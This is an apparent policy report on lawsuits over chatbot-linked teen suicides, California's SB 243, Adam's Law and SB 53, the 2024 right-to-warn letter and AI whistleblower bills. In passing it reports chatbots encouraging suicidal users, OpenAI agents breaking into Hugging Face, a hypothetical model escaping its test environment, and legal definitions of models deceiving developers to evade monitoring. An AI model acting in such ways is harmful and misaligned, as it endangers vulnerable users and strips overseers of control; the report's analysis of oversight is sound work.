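In a filing of November 25, 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, citing a "full reading of his chat history" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had been having recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it.

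This defence is stronger than a bare denial, because suicide rarely has a single cause and a history of suicidal thoughts is a known risk factor. But it does not fully answer the parents' case, since a product can make an existing danger worse. A hundred referrals to a hotline also mean that the software detected the danger a hundred times and the conversations continued. A jury would have to decide whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had ended the conversations or alerted somebody.

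That question is now part of a larger proceeding. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the Raines' suit and others against OpenAI to proceed together. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counted 12. Several of the cases involve adults. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a "software based service", and as of May 2026 the California court had not decided whether it was a product. Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, though ChatGPT writes its own replies.

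### New laws and lawsuits in 2026

On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed a second chatbot law, SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which restored much of what SB 243 had lost. SB 243's special duties to children applied only when an operator knew that a user was a minor, so a company could avoid them by not asking users' ages. Adam's Law requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Operators that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, submit to independent audits, and switch off long-term memory of conversations by default. Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

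The governor accepted strict rules for children's chatbots eleven months after vetoing AB 1064. Adam's Law sets rules for admitting children safely, while AB 1064 might have shut them out. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote Adam's Law with two others, had also written AB 1064, so the debate did not have to start over.

Other states have acted too. Colorado passed a law in 2026 requiring chatbot services to estimate users' ages. In October, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a law that bars 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, such as encouraging self-harm and pretending to be human. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

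State attorneys general have used their existing powers to sue OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. They mainly allege that OpenAI deceived parents and the public by saying its products were safe when they were not. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. If OpenAI misled parents about safety, the states may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, much as the states that sued the tobacco companies did not have to defend any one smoker's choices.

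Private suits also continue. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the families, announced new suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib.

### The four conditions

The deaths of Sewell and Adam and the report on Meta's rules were separate exposures involving different companies, and none met all four tests when it became public.

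| Condition | Setzer suit, October 2024 | Meta's rules, August 2025 | Raine suit, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | Present | Absent | Present |
| Damning internal document | Absent | Partly present | Absent |
| Standing authority | Partly present | Partly present | Partly present |
| Graspable harm | Present | Present | Present |

Both boys were identifiable victims, and their conversations with the chatbots were specific evidence of a link to their deaths. OpenAI's reply makes that link less certain in Adam's case but does not remove it. The boys' ages also mattered, since a 14-year-old is much harder to blame than a smoker, especially for trusting an app that, according to Garcia, its makers marketed as safe for children of 12. The Meta report was based on a set of rules, which did not name any child that a Meta chatbot had harmed.

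The conversations also made the harm easy to grasp. Readers can understand that a chatbot encouraged a suicidal boy without knowing how a language model works. Chatbots leave transcripts in plain English, whereas the evidence against diethylene glycol was chemical and the evidence against cigarettes was statistical. However, a transcript does not show what anyone at the company knew, and it may be unavailable. Garcia told senators that she had not seen her son's final messages, because Character Technologies claimed them as "trade secrets".

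Internal documents played a small part in the first suit. Garcia's lawyers argued that Google knew of a danger because its employees had raised concerns in 2021 about people reading too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The judge found this enough for the claim to proceed. Goldman objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not yet consider anything Google did afterwards to correct the problem. The words the court quoted also appear in a research paper that Google employees co-wrote and published in 2021, so they were hardly secret. A better example of a secret emerged months later, when an unidentified former employee of Character.AI said that Google had warned the company in early 2024 that it might remove the app from its store over the safety of teenagers. The public has not seen the warning.

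Meta's rules were far more embarrassing than either, but they only partly fit the definition. They show that staff considered and approved romantic talk with children, but not that anyone at Meta recognised a danger and hid it, as Brown and Williamson's lawyers had done. The difference seems to have had little effect on how people reacted, and official written permission may anger readers more than a concealed warning would.

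Still, the document does not seem to have been necessary for SB 243. The state Senate first passed the bill before Reuters published its reporting. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* cites both deaths and the FTC's inquiry to explain why the law was needed, but does not mention Meta's rules. Congress also legislated without a damning document in 1938.

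The FTC could demand answers, state attorneys general could sue over deceptive claims, and families could sue over defective products, though it was unclear whether free speech protections or Section 230 barred those suits. Nobody could require a company to have a crisis protocol before it released a chatbot. As with the elixir, officials could investigate but had too little power to prevent the next case. Legislators filled part of that gap.

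A bill, SB 243, was also pending, and the industry could accept its final version. A company can meet most of the bill's requirements with some notices, a filter that detects talk of self-harm and a link to a hotline. These cost much less than redesigning a product or giving up teenage users.

### What carries over to frontier models

OpenAI, Google and Meta face chatbot rules that they did not face in 2024, but the rules concern how a chatbot treats children and people in crisis. A developer can comply with SB 243 without changing how it trains a model or testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The law's definition of a companion chatbot also excludes bots that a company uses only for "internal research", and developers do much of their work with their most capable models before any customer sees them. California dealt with catastrophic risk separately, in SB 53.

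The families' campaign helped create legal requirements that lawmakers could reuse for frontier AI. Adam's Law requires an assessment before release and an outside audit, which many people also want for frontier models. Lawmakers could add to the list of harms to be assessed more easily than they could create the duty to assess them. But the existing list covers harms to children, such as physical injury, severe psychological harm and invasions of privacy, and each had families or advocates to describe it to legislators, whereas nobody is in that position for the harms a future model might cause.

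AB 316, a law that Newsom announced alongside SB 243, already applies beyond chatbots and minors. It prevents anyone who develops, alters or uses an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. This could matter a good deal if an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, damages somebody's computers or business, although the injured party would still have to prove causation.

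The attorneys general have also begun to use child-safety suits to raise other dangers. Their October complaints are mostly about suicide, violence and children's data, but they also include allegations about "rogue" OpenAI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions. Iowa added a separate count on how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states' claims about agents, however, relied on a newer exposure, OpenAI's own admissions about its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

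## The 2024 right-to-warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for the right to warn the public about their employers' technology. They worried mostly about harms that had not happened yet. Members of Congress have since written three proposals that would give AI workers part of that right, but none had become law by early December 2026.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

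The right-to-warn letter followed a dispute over what people had to sign when they left OpenAI. The company paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the business that vests, or becomes the employee's own, over time. The paperwork for departing employees included a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who broke the promise stood to lose all their vested equity, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2024).

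OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had joined the company hoping that it would invest more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and left after concluding that it would not, VentureBeat reported. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, risking equity that *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts at nearly $2 million.

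Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the agreements in mid-May 2024. People were already paying attention to OpenAI, which had released its GPT-4o model on May 13. Jan Leike had just resigned as co-leader of a team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and wrote on May 17 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By May 23, CNBC had reported on an internal memo that released former employees from the clauses. OpenAI later told senators that it had voided them for all current and former staff.

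OpenAI had backed down in about a week. Massengill took longer to answer for its elixir, and the cigarette makers took years. But OpenAI was giving up a contract term it could easily do without, and no official had ordered it to. The change did nothing for employees of other developers.

### The letter and its four principles

On June 4, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and 11 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees signed by name: Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked at OpenAI. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee of these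 companies to sign by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with the public, and they had financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments could supervise them properly, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account, and confidentiality agreements kept those employees quiet. The letter therefore asked companies to commit to four principles:

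- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money or equity that the critic had already earned.
- They would set up a way for current and former staff to raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with a qualified independent organisation.
- They would support open criticism and let staff take their concerns to the public as well, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
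- They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

A company could reasonably object to the last principle, because an employee may be wrong about a danger, and the details of a model's weaknesses could help a rival or a criminal. The signatories partly accepted this objection, agreeing that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily and that staff should first try an adequate anonymous channel if one existed. They did not explain who would decide whether a channel was adequate.

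The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not help them. Such laws mostly protect people who report that an employer has broken the law, and many of the risks came from legal conduct. For example, if the Massengill company had dismissed a chemist in 1937 for complaining that nobody had tested the elixir on animals, the chemist would have had no violation to report, because the law did not require such tests.

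Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to pass stronger protections, describe the law in 2026 in similar terms. The United States has no single whistleblower statute. One federal act protects people who report dangers, but only if they work for the government. Federal law generally protects private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

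### Two exposures, weeks apart

The letter disclosed little. It listed several kinds of risk, from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction, but it did not describe a test result, an accident or a decision by managers. The news was that a group of insiders was worried and that some of them were afraid to give their names. Vox had already revealed the most concrete grievance behind the letter.

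According to the Warren letter, the New York Times article that introduced the right-to-warn letter also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022, as part of its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this and then admitted it. A safety procedure had failed at a named company, but there was no known victim.

The tests give different results for the exit agreements and for the letter.

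| Condition | Exit agreements, May 2024 | Letter, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | Present | Absent |
| Damning internal document | Partly present | Absent |
| Standing authority | Partly present | Partly present |
| Graspable harm | Present | Partly present |

Kokotajlo was the identifiable victim of the exit agreements, since OpenAI had made him choose between his money and his freedom to speak, a choice most workers can understand. But the harm to him came from an employment practice, and no member of the public could say that an OpenAI model had hurt them because an employee had kept quiet.

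The agreements were embarrassing in much the same way as Meta's chatbot rules later were, and they show that OpenAI was willing to lose goodwill to prevent criticism. They do not show what, if anything in particular, it wanted to hide. Unlike Brown and Williamson's papers, they reveal a method of silencing people but no danger in the product, so they meet half of the test.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment, had authority over part of what OpenAI had done. One of its rules prohibits impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the SEC, including through confidentiality agreements. Nobody had comparable authority over the risks described in the letter. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report some safety results to the government, but it did not let an agency keep a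 dangerous model off the market. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Graspable harm is partly present in the letter because extinction is easy to picture but very hard to connect to a chatbot. The signatories did not try to explain how one could lead to the other, which would have been difficult in a page of text.

### What can be traced to the letter

OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement clauses 12 days before the letter appeared, so Kokotajlo and the reporting deserve the credit for that change. OpenAI had also started an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024, which staff could use to raise concerns about safety or violations of the law. The company contacted staff again in July and updated its documents. By then it was dealing with the letter, a complaint to the SEC and questions from senators, and the public record doesn't show how much effect each had.

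In that complaint, dated July 1, 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged "systemic violations" of federal law. They told the SEC that the clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They said staff also had to keep the agreements themselves secret and give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers. They wanted the SEC to penalise OpenAI even if it was already reforming, so that other AI companies would not rely on a "code of silence".

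The complaint came 27 days after the letter and repeated its main grievance, so a connection is likely. But the complaint's legal basis was investor protection, so the SEC could have upheld every allegation without considering whether any OpenAI model was safe. OpenAI does not appear to have received a penalty over the agreements.

Members of Congress then wrote to OpenAI three times in under three weeks. Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four other senators wrote on July 22, Chuck Grassley of Iowa on August 1, and Elizabeth Warren, with Representative Lori Trahan, on August 8. Warren and Trahan's letter has the clearest link to the open letter, which it discusses directly. They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had punished anyone for making one. They also requested a list of every time a product had bypassed safety procedures.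 Their questions covered the products as well as the contracts, but OpenAI could decline to answer them because the letter was not a subpoena.

In their letter, the two legislators also wrongly attributed to the open letter a statement that the signatories had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The open letter has no such line, but Kokotajlo had said much the same about why he resigned. The legislators had evidently mixed up the open letter with the newspaper coverage and Kokotajlo's own account. Others in Washington may have done the same, which makes it hard to say how much the open letter achieved by itself.

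Grassley introduced the first bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on May 15, 2025, 345 days after the letter. Five other senators from both parties joined him, including Schatz. Both he and Grassley had written to OpenAI the summer before. In explaining why the sponsors wanted the law, Senator Coons's office blamed restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements for discouraging staff from going to the federal government (*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

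So the exit agreements are more likely than the letter to have caused the bill. The letter probably contributed the idea that AI workers need protection when they report a danger that is not illegal. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that supports the bill, praised the letter's signatories in its announcement. However, Congress had used a standard based on danger for government employees long before 2024, and Grassley told an interviewer that most of the whistleblowers he dealt with came from government. He could have taken the standard from the rules for those employees without reading the letter.

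### The "substantial and specific danger" standard

Under Grassley's bill, a worker could report a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The worker would need a reasonable belief, not proof. A worker who faced retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then sue in federal court, where the remedies include reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for other losses. Companies could not make staff waive these rights in an employment contract.

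Courts have been interpreting "substantial and specific danger" in government employees' cases for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was and how soon it might come in deciding whether a danger was specific, and how serious the consequences would be in deciding whether it was substantial. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required anything close to a catastrophe. The standard is therefore much broader than SB 53's, which for most frontier AI workers protects warnings about a danger only if it is catastrophic.

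Sayidali and colleagues apply the bill to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Suppose an OpenAI employee had noticed beforehand that a model might escape its test environment and attack another company, and had told a government body. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected that employee. The employee would have a fairly strong case under the bill, because they could identify the model, the weakness and the likely result.

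A warning like the one in the 2024 letter would have more difficulty meeting this standard. The letter described dangers from future systems without giving a date or identifying a particular fault, and a court might well call that speculative. The standard suits an engineer who has found a specific flaw and knows that managers are ignoring it. It might not help someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, and several of the signatories seem to have been closer to that position.

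### Where the bills stand

| Proposal | Protection for AI workers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bars retaliation for reporting legal violations or substantial and specific dangers | Still in committee after its introduction in May 2025 |
| Grassley and Coons's defence-bill amendment | Nearly identical, but also covers contractors | Filed in June 2026; final defence bill not yet public |
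| Great American AI Act | Includes a section against retaliation | Discussion draft, published in June 2026 |

The Senate referred the original bill to its health, education, labour and pensions committee on the day Grassley introduced it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups urged the health committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill. More than a year after the bill's introduction, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the referral as the latest action.

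In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons of Delaware proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with almost the same protections. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a measure attached to it does not need a separate vote in each chamber. But senators propose hundreds of amendments, and the Congressional Record lists many as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning the Senate has received them but not taken them up.

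The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). House and Senate leaders were still preparing the final package on December 4. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they had agreed to add three bills restricting exports of AI chips to China. AI measures could therefore still be added at that stage, but the chip bills had the approval of the leaders and the relevant committee chairman. It was not public whether the whistleblower amendment had similar support.

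The Great American AI Act is much broader. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, who had co-signed Warren's letter, published it on June 4, 2026, two years to the day after the open letter. Obernolte's office described it in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) as a text for comment before formal introduction. The draft also deals with the products, since it would require frontier developers to publish safety information and would create a system of independent audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the whistleblower section is one part of a bargain in which states would lose some of their power to regulate AI for three years. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers did not expect the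 draft to get through committee or the House.

All three proposals will lapse unless Congress passes them before the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Their sponsors could reintroduce them. The change of majority would not necessarily hurt the whistleblower bill, since half of its original backers were Democrats.

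### An early success or a dispute about contracts

All this could mean that exposure works on AI companies much as it did on drug makers. Vox embarrassed OpenAI into changing its contracts within about a week, members of both parties were asking questions by August, and a bipartisan bill followed in under a year. If the defence bill includes the amendment, exposure of the exit agreements will have led to regulation. Even if Congress leaves it out, the text will be ready when another insider comes forward. The elixir deaths and thalidomide both suggest that having a text ready is useful.

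A less flattering reading is that the episode was entirely about terms of employment. OpenAI changed a contract, the SEC complaint concerned contracts, and Grassley's bill is about how companies treat their staff. None of these would oblige a developer to test a model, repair it or delay its release. The Great American AI Act would go further by setting rules on audits, but it draws on a wider debate about regulating AI, and there is little reason to credit the letter with those rules.

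The second reading fits the results better so far. It also fits the four conditions, because legislators responded to what the exposures had revealed. The public had seen an unfair contract with a named victim, and legislators proposed to ban such contracts. The signatories had not shown the public a dangerous product, and could not easily do so without breaking the agreements they were complaining about.

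Whistleblower laws in finance have usually come after a disaster. Sayidali and colleagues trace one set of protections to the collapse of the energy company Enron and another to the 2008 financial crisis. They urge Congress to act on AI before a comparable disaster. Their advice is sensible, but their examples also help explain why a bill that had support from both parties, but no known disaster to prompt it, could spend its first year in committee.

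Passing the bill would make some later exposures more likely, since staff who are safe from dismissal can tell officials which records to ask for. It would not stop every form of pressure. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. A law against retaliation would let her sue, but she would still have to show why the company dismissed her.

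The bill is also narrower than the letter. It would protect a worker who went to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager, but not one who went to a newspaper. Merrell Williams's tobacco papers reached the public through the press and a university, and an AI employee who released test results the same way could still lose their job. The signatories had asked for the freedom to go public in their third and fourth principles. Without it, the public would depend on officials to pass on what they heard, or on insiders willing to take the risk anyway, as an Anthropic researcher did by resigning publicly in September 2026.

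## The whistleblower clauses of California's SB 53

While the federal whistleblower bills waited in Congress, California gave some AI workers the right to report dangers even when no law has been broken. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its whistleblower clauses protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not staff who take the same information to a newspaper or an outside evaluator. This gap mattered in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and one of them said the reason was how he had communicated with an evaluator.

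### A law without a disaster behind it

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. He then asked Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to prepare a report on how the state should govern AI. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani et al.) in June. The report took no position on any bill. It argued that lawmakers should consider predictions, simulations and the history of other industries, as well as harms that had already happened. Its "trust but verify" approach combined published safety information with ways for outsiders to check it.

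Whistleblower protection was one of the easier parts of the California working group's draft report to support. In their comments on the draft, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) called such protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions". State Senator Scott Wiener, a sponsor of SB 1047, was already taking SB 53 through the legislature. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the version that the state Senate passed on May 28 was a whistleblower bill. By September it also required developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents.

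The working group influenced the final text. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) refers to the group or its report in two of its opening findings. Another finding repeats, almost word for word, the report's statement that whistleblower protections and public information are "key instruments to increase transparency". But the report's list also included third-party evaluations, which the legislators left out. The report also recommended a safe harbor, or legal protection, for outside evaluators, and the Act has none.

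No disaster or leak prompted SB 53. The law's findings describe what advanced systems "could" do and name no victim or company, so it is not exposure-driven regulation in the way the 1938 drug law was. OpenAI's exit agreements may have influenced its ban on contracts that stop staff from reporting dangers, but the findings do not mention the agreements.

Several other things helped SB 53 pass without a disaster. Legislators had already spent a year arguing over SB 1047, and the governor had asked for the report that SB 53 drew on. The largest companies could also accept the law, since, according to its findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law is correspondingly mild. It did not give any California agency the power the FDA gained in 1938 to keep a product off the market.

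### Who may report, what and to whom

SB 53 applies to any frontier developer, which it defines as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a *large frontier developer* and has extra duties. OpenAI is one, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

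The new protection is for a *covered employee*, meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A *critical safety incident* is any of the following:

- Someone obtains, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
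- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The Act defines the term twice. Property damage from stolen weights counts in determining which employees are covered, but not in determining which incidents a company must report to the state. The difference could matter to security staff because, as the Institute points out, anyone who protects a developer's data is in some sense addressing the risk of weight theft. A broad reading could therefore cover much of the workforce, while a narrow one might cover only the people on the safety team who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading applies.

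A covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows either that the developer has violated the Act or that its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The quoted words closely resemble the standard for federal employees, but the link to a catastrophic risk makes the danger test much narrower.

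A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The Act excludes lawful activity by the federal government and does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

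The employee may take the information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025), by a researcher at Princeton, objects that it is unclear whether a member of Congress is a federal authority, and whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the country's. The Act seems to mean California's, because it tells the Attorney General to report on these disclosures to the state legislature. The doubt about Congress is more serious, since legislators have been among the most active recipients of complaints about AI companies.

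California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still applies as well. It protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law to a government agency or to someone at work with authority over the matter. SB 53 confirms that this includes violations of SB 53 itself. Protection therefore depends on both the person's job and the kind of problem:

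| What the person reports to the Attorney General | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor or outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violation of SB 53 | Protected | Protected by the general law | Not protected |
| A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| A smaller danger that breaks no law | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

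The last column matters because, as the Institute notes, frontier developers often use contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour. Contractors who work full time for one company over a long period could argue in court that they are really employees.

### Contracts, the internal channel and retaliation

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from having a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. If this ban had been in force in 2024, OpenAI could not have made a safety researcher give up the right to go to the Attorney General. But SB 53 would still have allowed a promise not to criticise the company in public, because the Act does not list the public among the recipients of protected disclosures. The Act also does not mention former employees, and most of the people who signed the 2024 right-to-warn letter by name had already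 left their companies.

Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, through workplace notices or in writing at least once a year. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send any covered employee who uses it a monthly update on what the company has found and done. They must share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but a report accusing one of them does not have to go to that person. This comes close to the anonymous route to the board that the right-to-warn signatories had requested. They had also wanted the channel to reach regulators and an independent organisation, which SB 53 does not require.

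An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous reporting channel, but needs reasonable cause, a stricter standard, to be protected from retaliation. The Institute gives the example of someone who reports a sincere but poorly supported concern and then loses their anonymity. That person has used the channel properly but may have no claim under the new clauses if the company punishes them.

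In court, the burden of proof favours the employee. Suppose an engineer reports a danger in March and loses her job in May, and the company blames her performance. She has to show that her report was, more likely than not, one of the reasons for the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. Shifting the burden helps the employee because the employer controls most of the records about why it dismissed her.

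A judge can also order a temporary halt to the retaliation. The judge must consider whether letting the retaliation continue would frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins may recover legal fees.

Luskin objects that the Act does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages. The Institute expects a successful whistleblower to receive damages, because the Act adds to the remedies in other California laws. The Institute is probably right about damages, and Luskin accepts that employees can already sue when a firing violates public policy. But Luskin points out that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, which the federal whistleblower bill would void. Arbitration is usually private, so a company could compensate a researcher without any of its records becoming public.

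The state's Labor Commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, while a large developer that breaks the Act's disclosure rules can owe up to $1 million. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the cost of a lawsuit and the publicity would probably deter retaliation more than the fine.

### What happens to a report

A report to the Attorney General does not become public, because SB 53 exempts it from the state's public records law. The exemption also covers the incident reports that companies send to the Office of Emergency Services. Either office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must also give the legislature and governor a yearly report on the disclosures it has reviewed. The yearly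 report must be anonymous and combine information from many disclosures, so it need not identify any company or danger.

The whistleblower clauses move information from a company to officials, who may or may not release it, so they do not produce exposures in the sense used here. One advantage is that an employee can describe a weakness without telling criminals how to exploit it. But a disclosure that stays in the Attorney General's files puts no pressure on legislators, because voters do not know about it.

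Officials may also be unable to do much with what they learn. The Institute explains that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when something is dangerous but legal, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns that a model could help someone build a weapon, but it does not give the recipient authority to delay the model's release.

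In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's modest aims. They argue that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late ones leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that later laws can use. They accept that it should not be the last word, and want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several of them also worked on the 2025 California Report, so this is more a progress report by some of the approach's designers than an independent assessment. They can fairly claim some influence, since New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

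### Whether the protection is too narrow

Critics object most to the threshold for a catastrophic risk. Luskin calls it arbitrary and too high, and notes that the main whistleblower law for finance sets no minimum loss. The Institute calculates that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, whereas New York protects employees who report significant danger to even one person. The words "single incident" narrow the definition further. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 105 people, but in separate homes over several weeks, and a court might not treat such deaths as one incident. The suicides that led to California's chatbot law would not qualify either. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person orders a model to carry out, however much damage it does.

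Some of the criticism makes the test sound harder to meet than it is. The Act uses incidents to decide which employees are covered, but a covered employee can report a risk before any incident happens. Luskin argues that concerns should not have to result in such dramatic events before someone can report them, which the Act does not require. Luskin's list of incidents also leaves out deception by a model, the one kind that requires no injury or damage. Nobody has to prove that 51 people would die, because reasonable cause to believe it is enough.

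The practical objection, which is harder to answer, is that an engineer who finds a flaw in a model's safeguards can rarely tell whether it would hurt 40 people or 400. Employees who are unsure whether the law protects them will probably hire a lawyer or keep quiet.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 made fewer people eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Legislators weakened the companion-chatbot bill in the same weeks, even with two boys' deaths in the news, so the lack of a disaster cannot fully explain why they weakened SB 53.

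The best defence of SB 53 is that its whistleblower clauses are only part of the protection. The right-to-warn signatories complained that ordinary law protects reports of illegal conduct, and that most AI risks were legal. SB 53 protects reports of legal dangers, though only for a few people and a few dangers. It also gives developers new duties, which makes more of their conduct illegal and so brings reports of it under ordinary law's protection.

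A large frontier developer must now publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these matters, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy probably broke no law unless it had deceived customers or investors.

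Because these are legal duties, any employee can report a breach, not just the safety team. An accountant who learned that managers had skipped a promised test could tell the Attorney General and be protected by the general law. The Institute regards this as the law's main achievement, though it calls the whistleblower clauses only a partial success. The duties also mean that an internal memo contradicting a published safety statement could be evidence of a violation.

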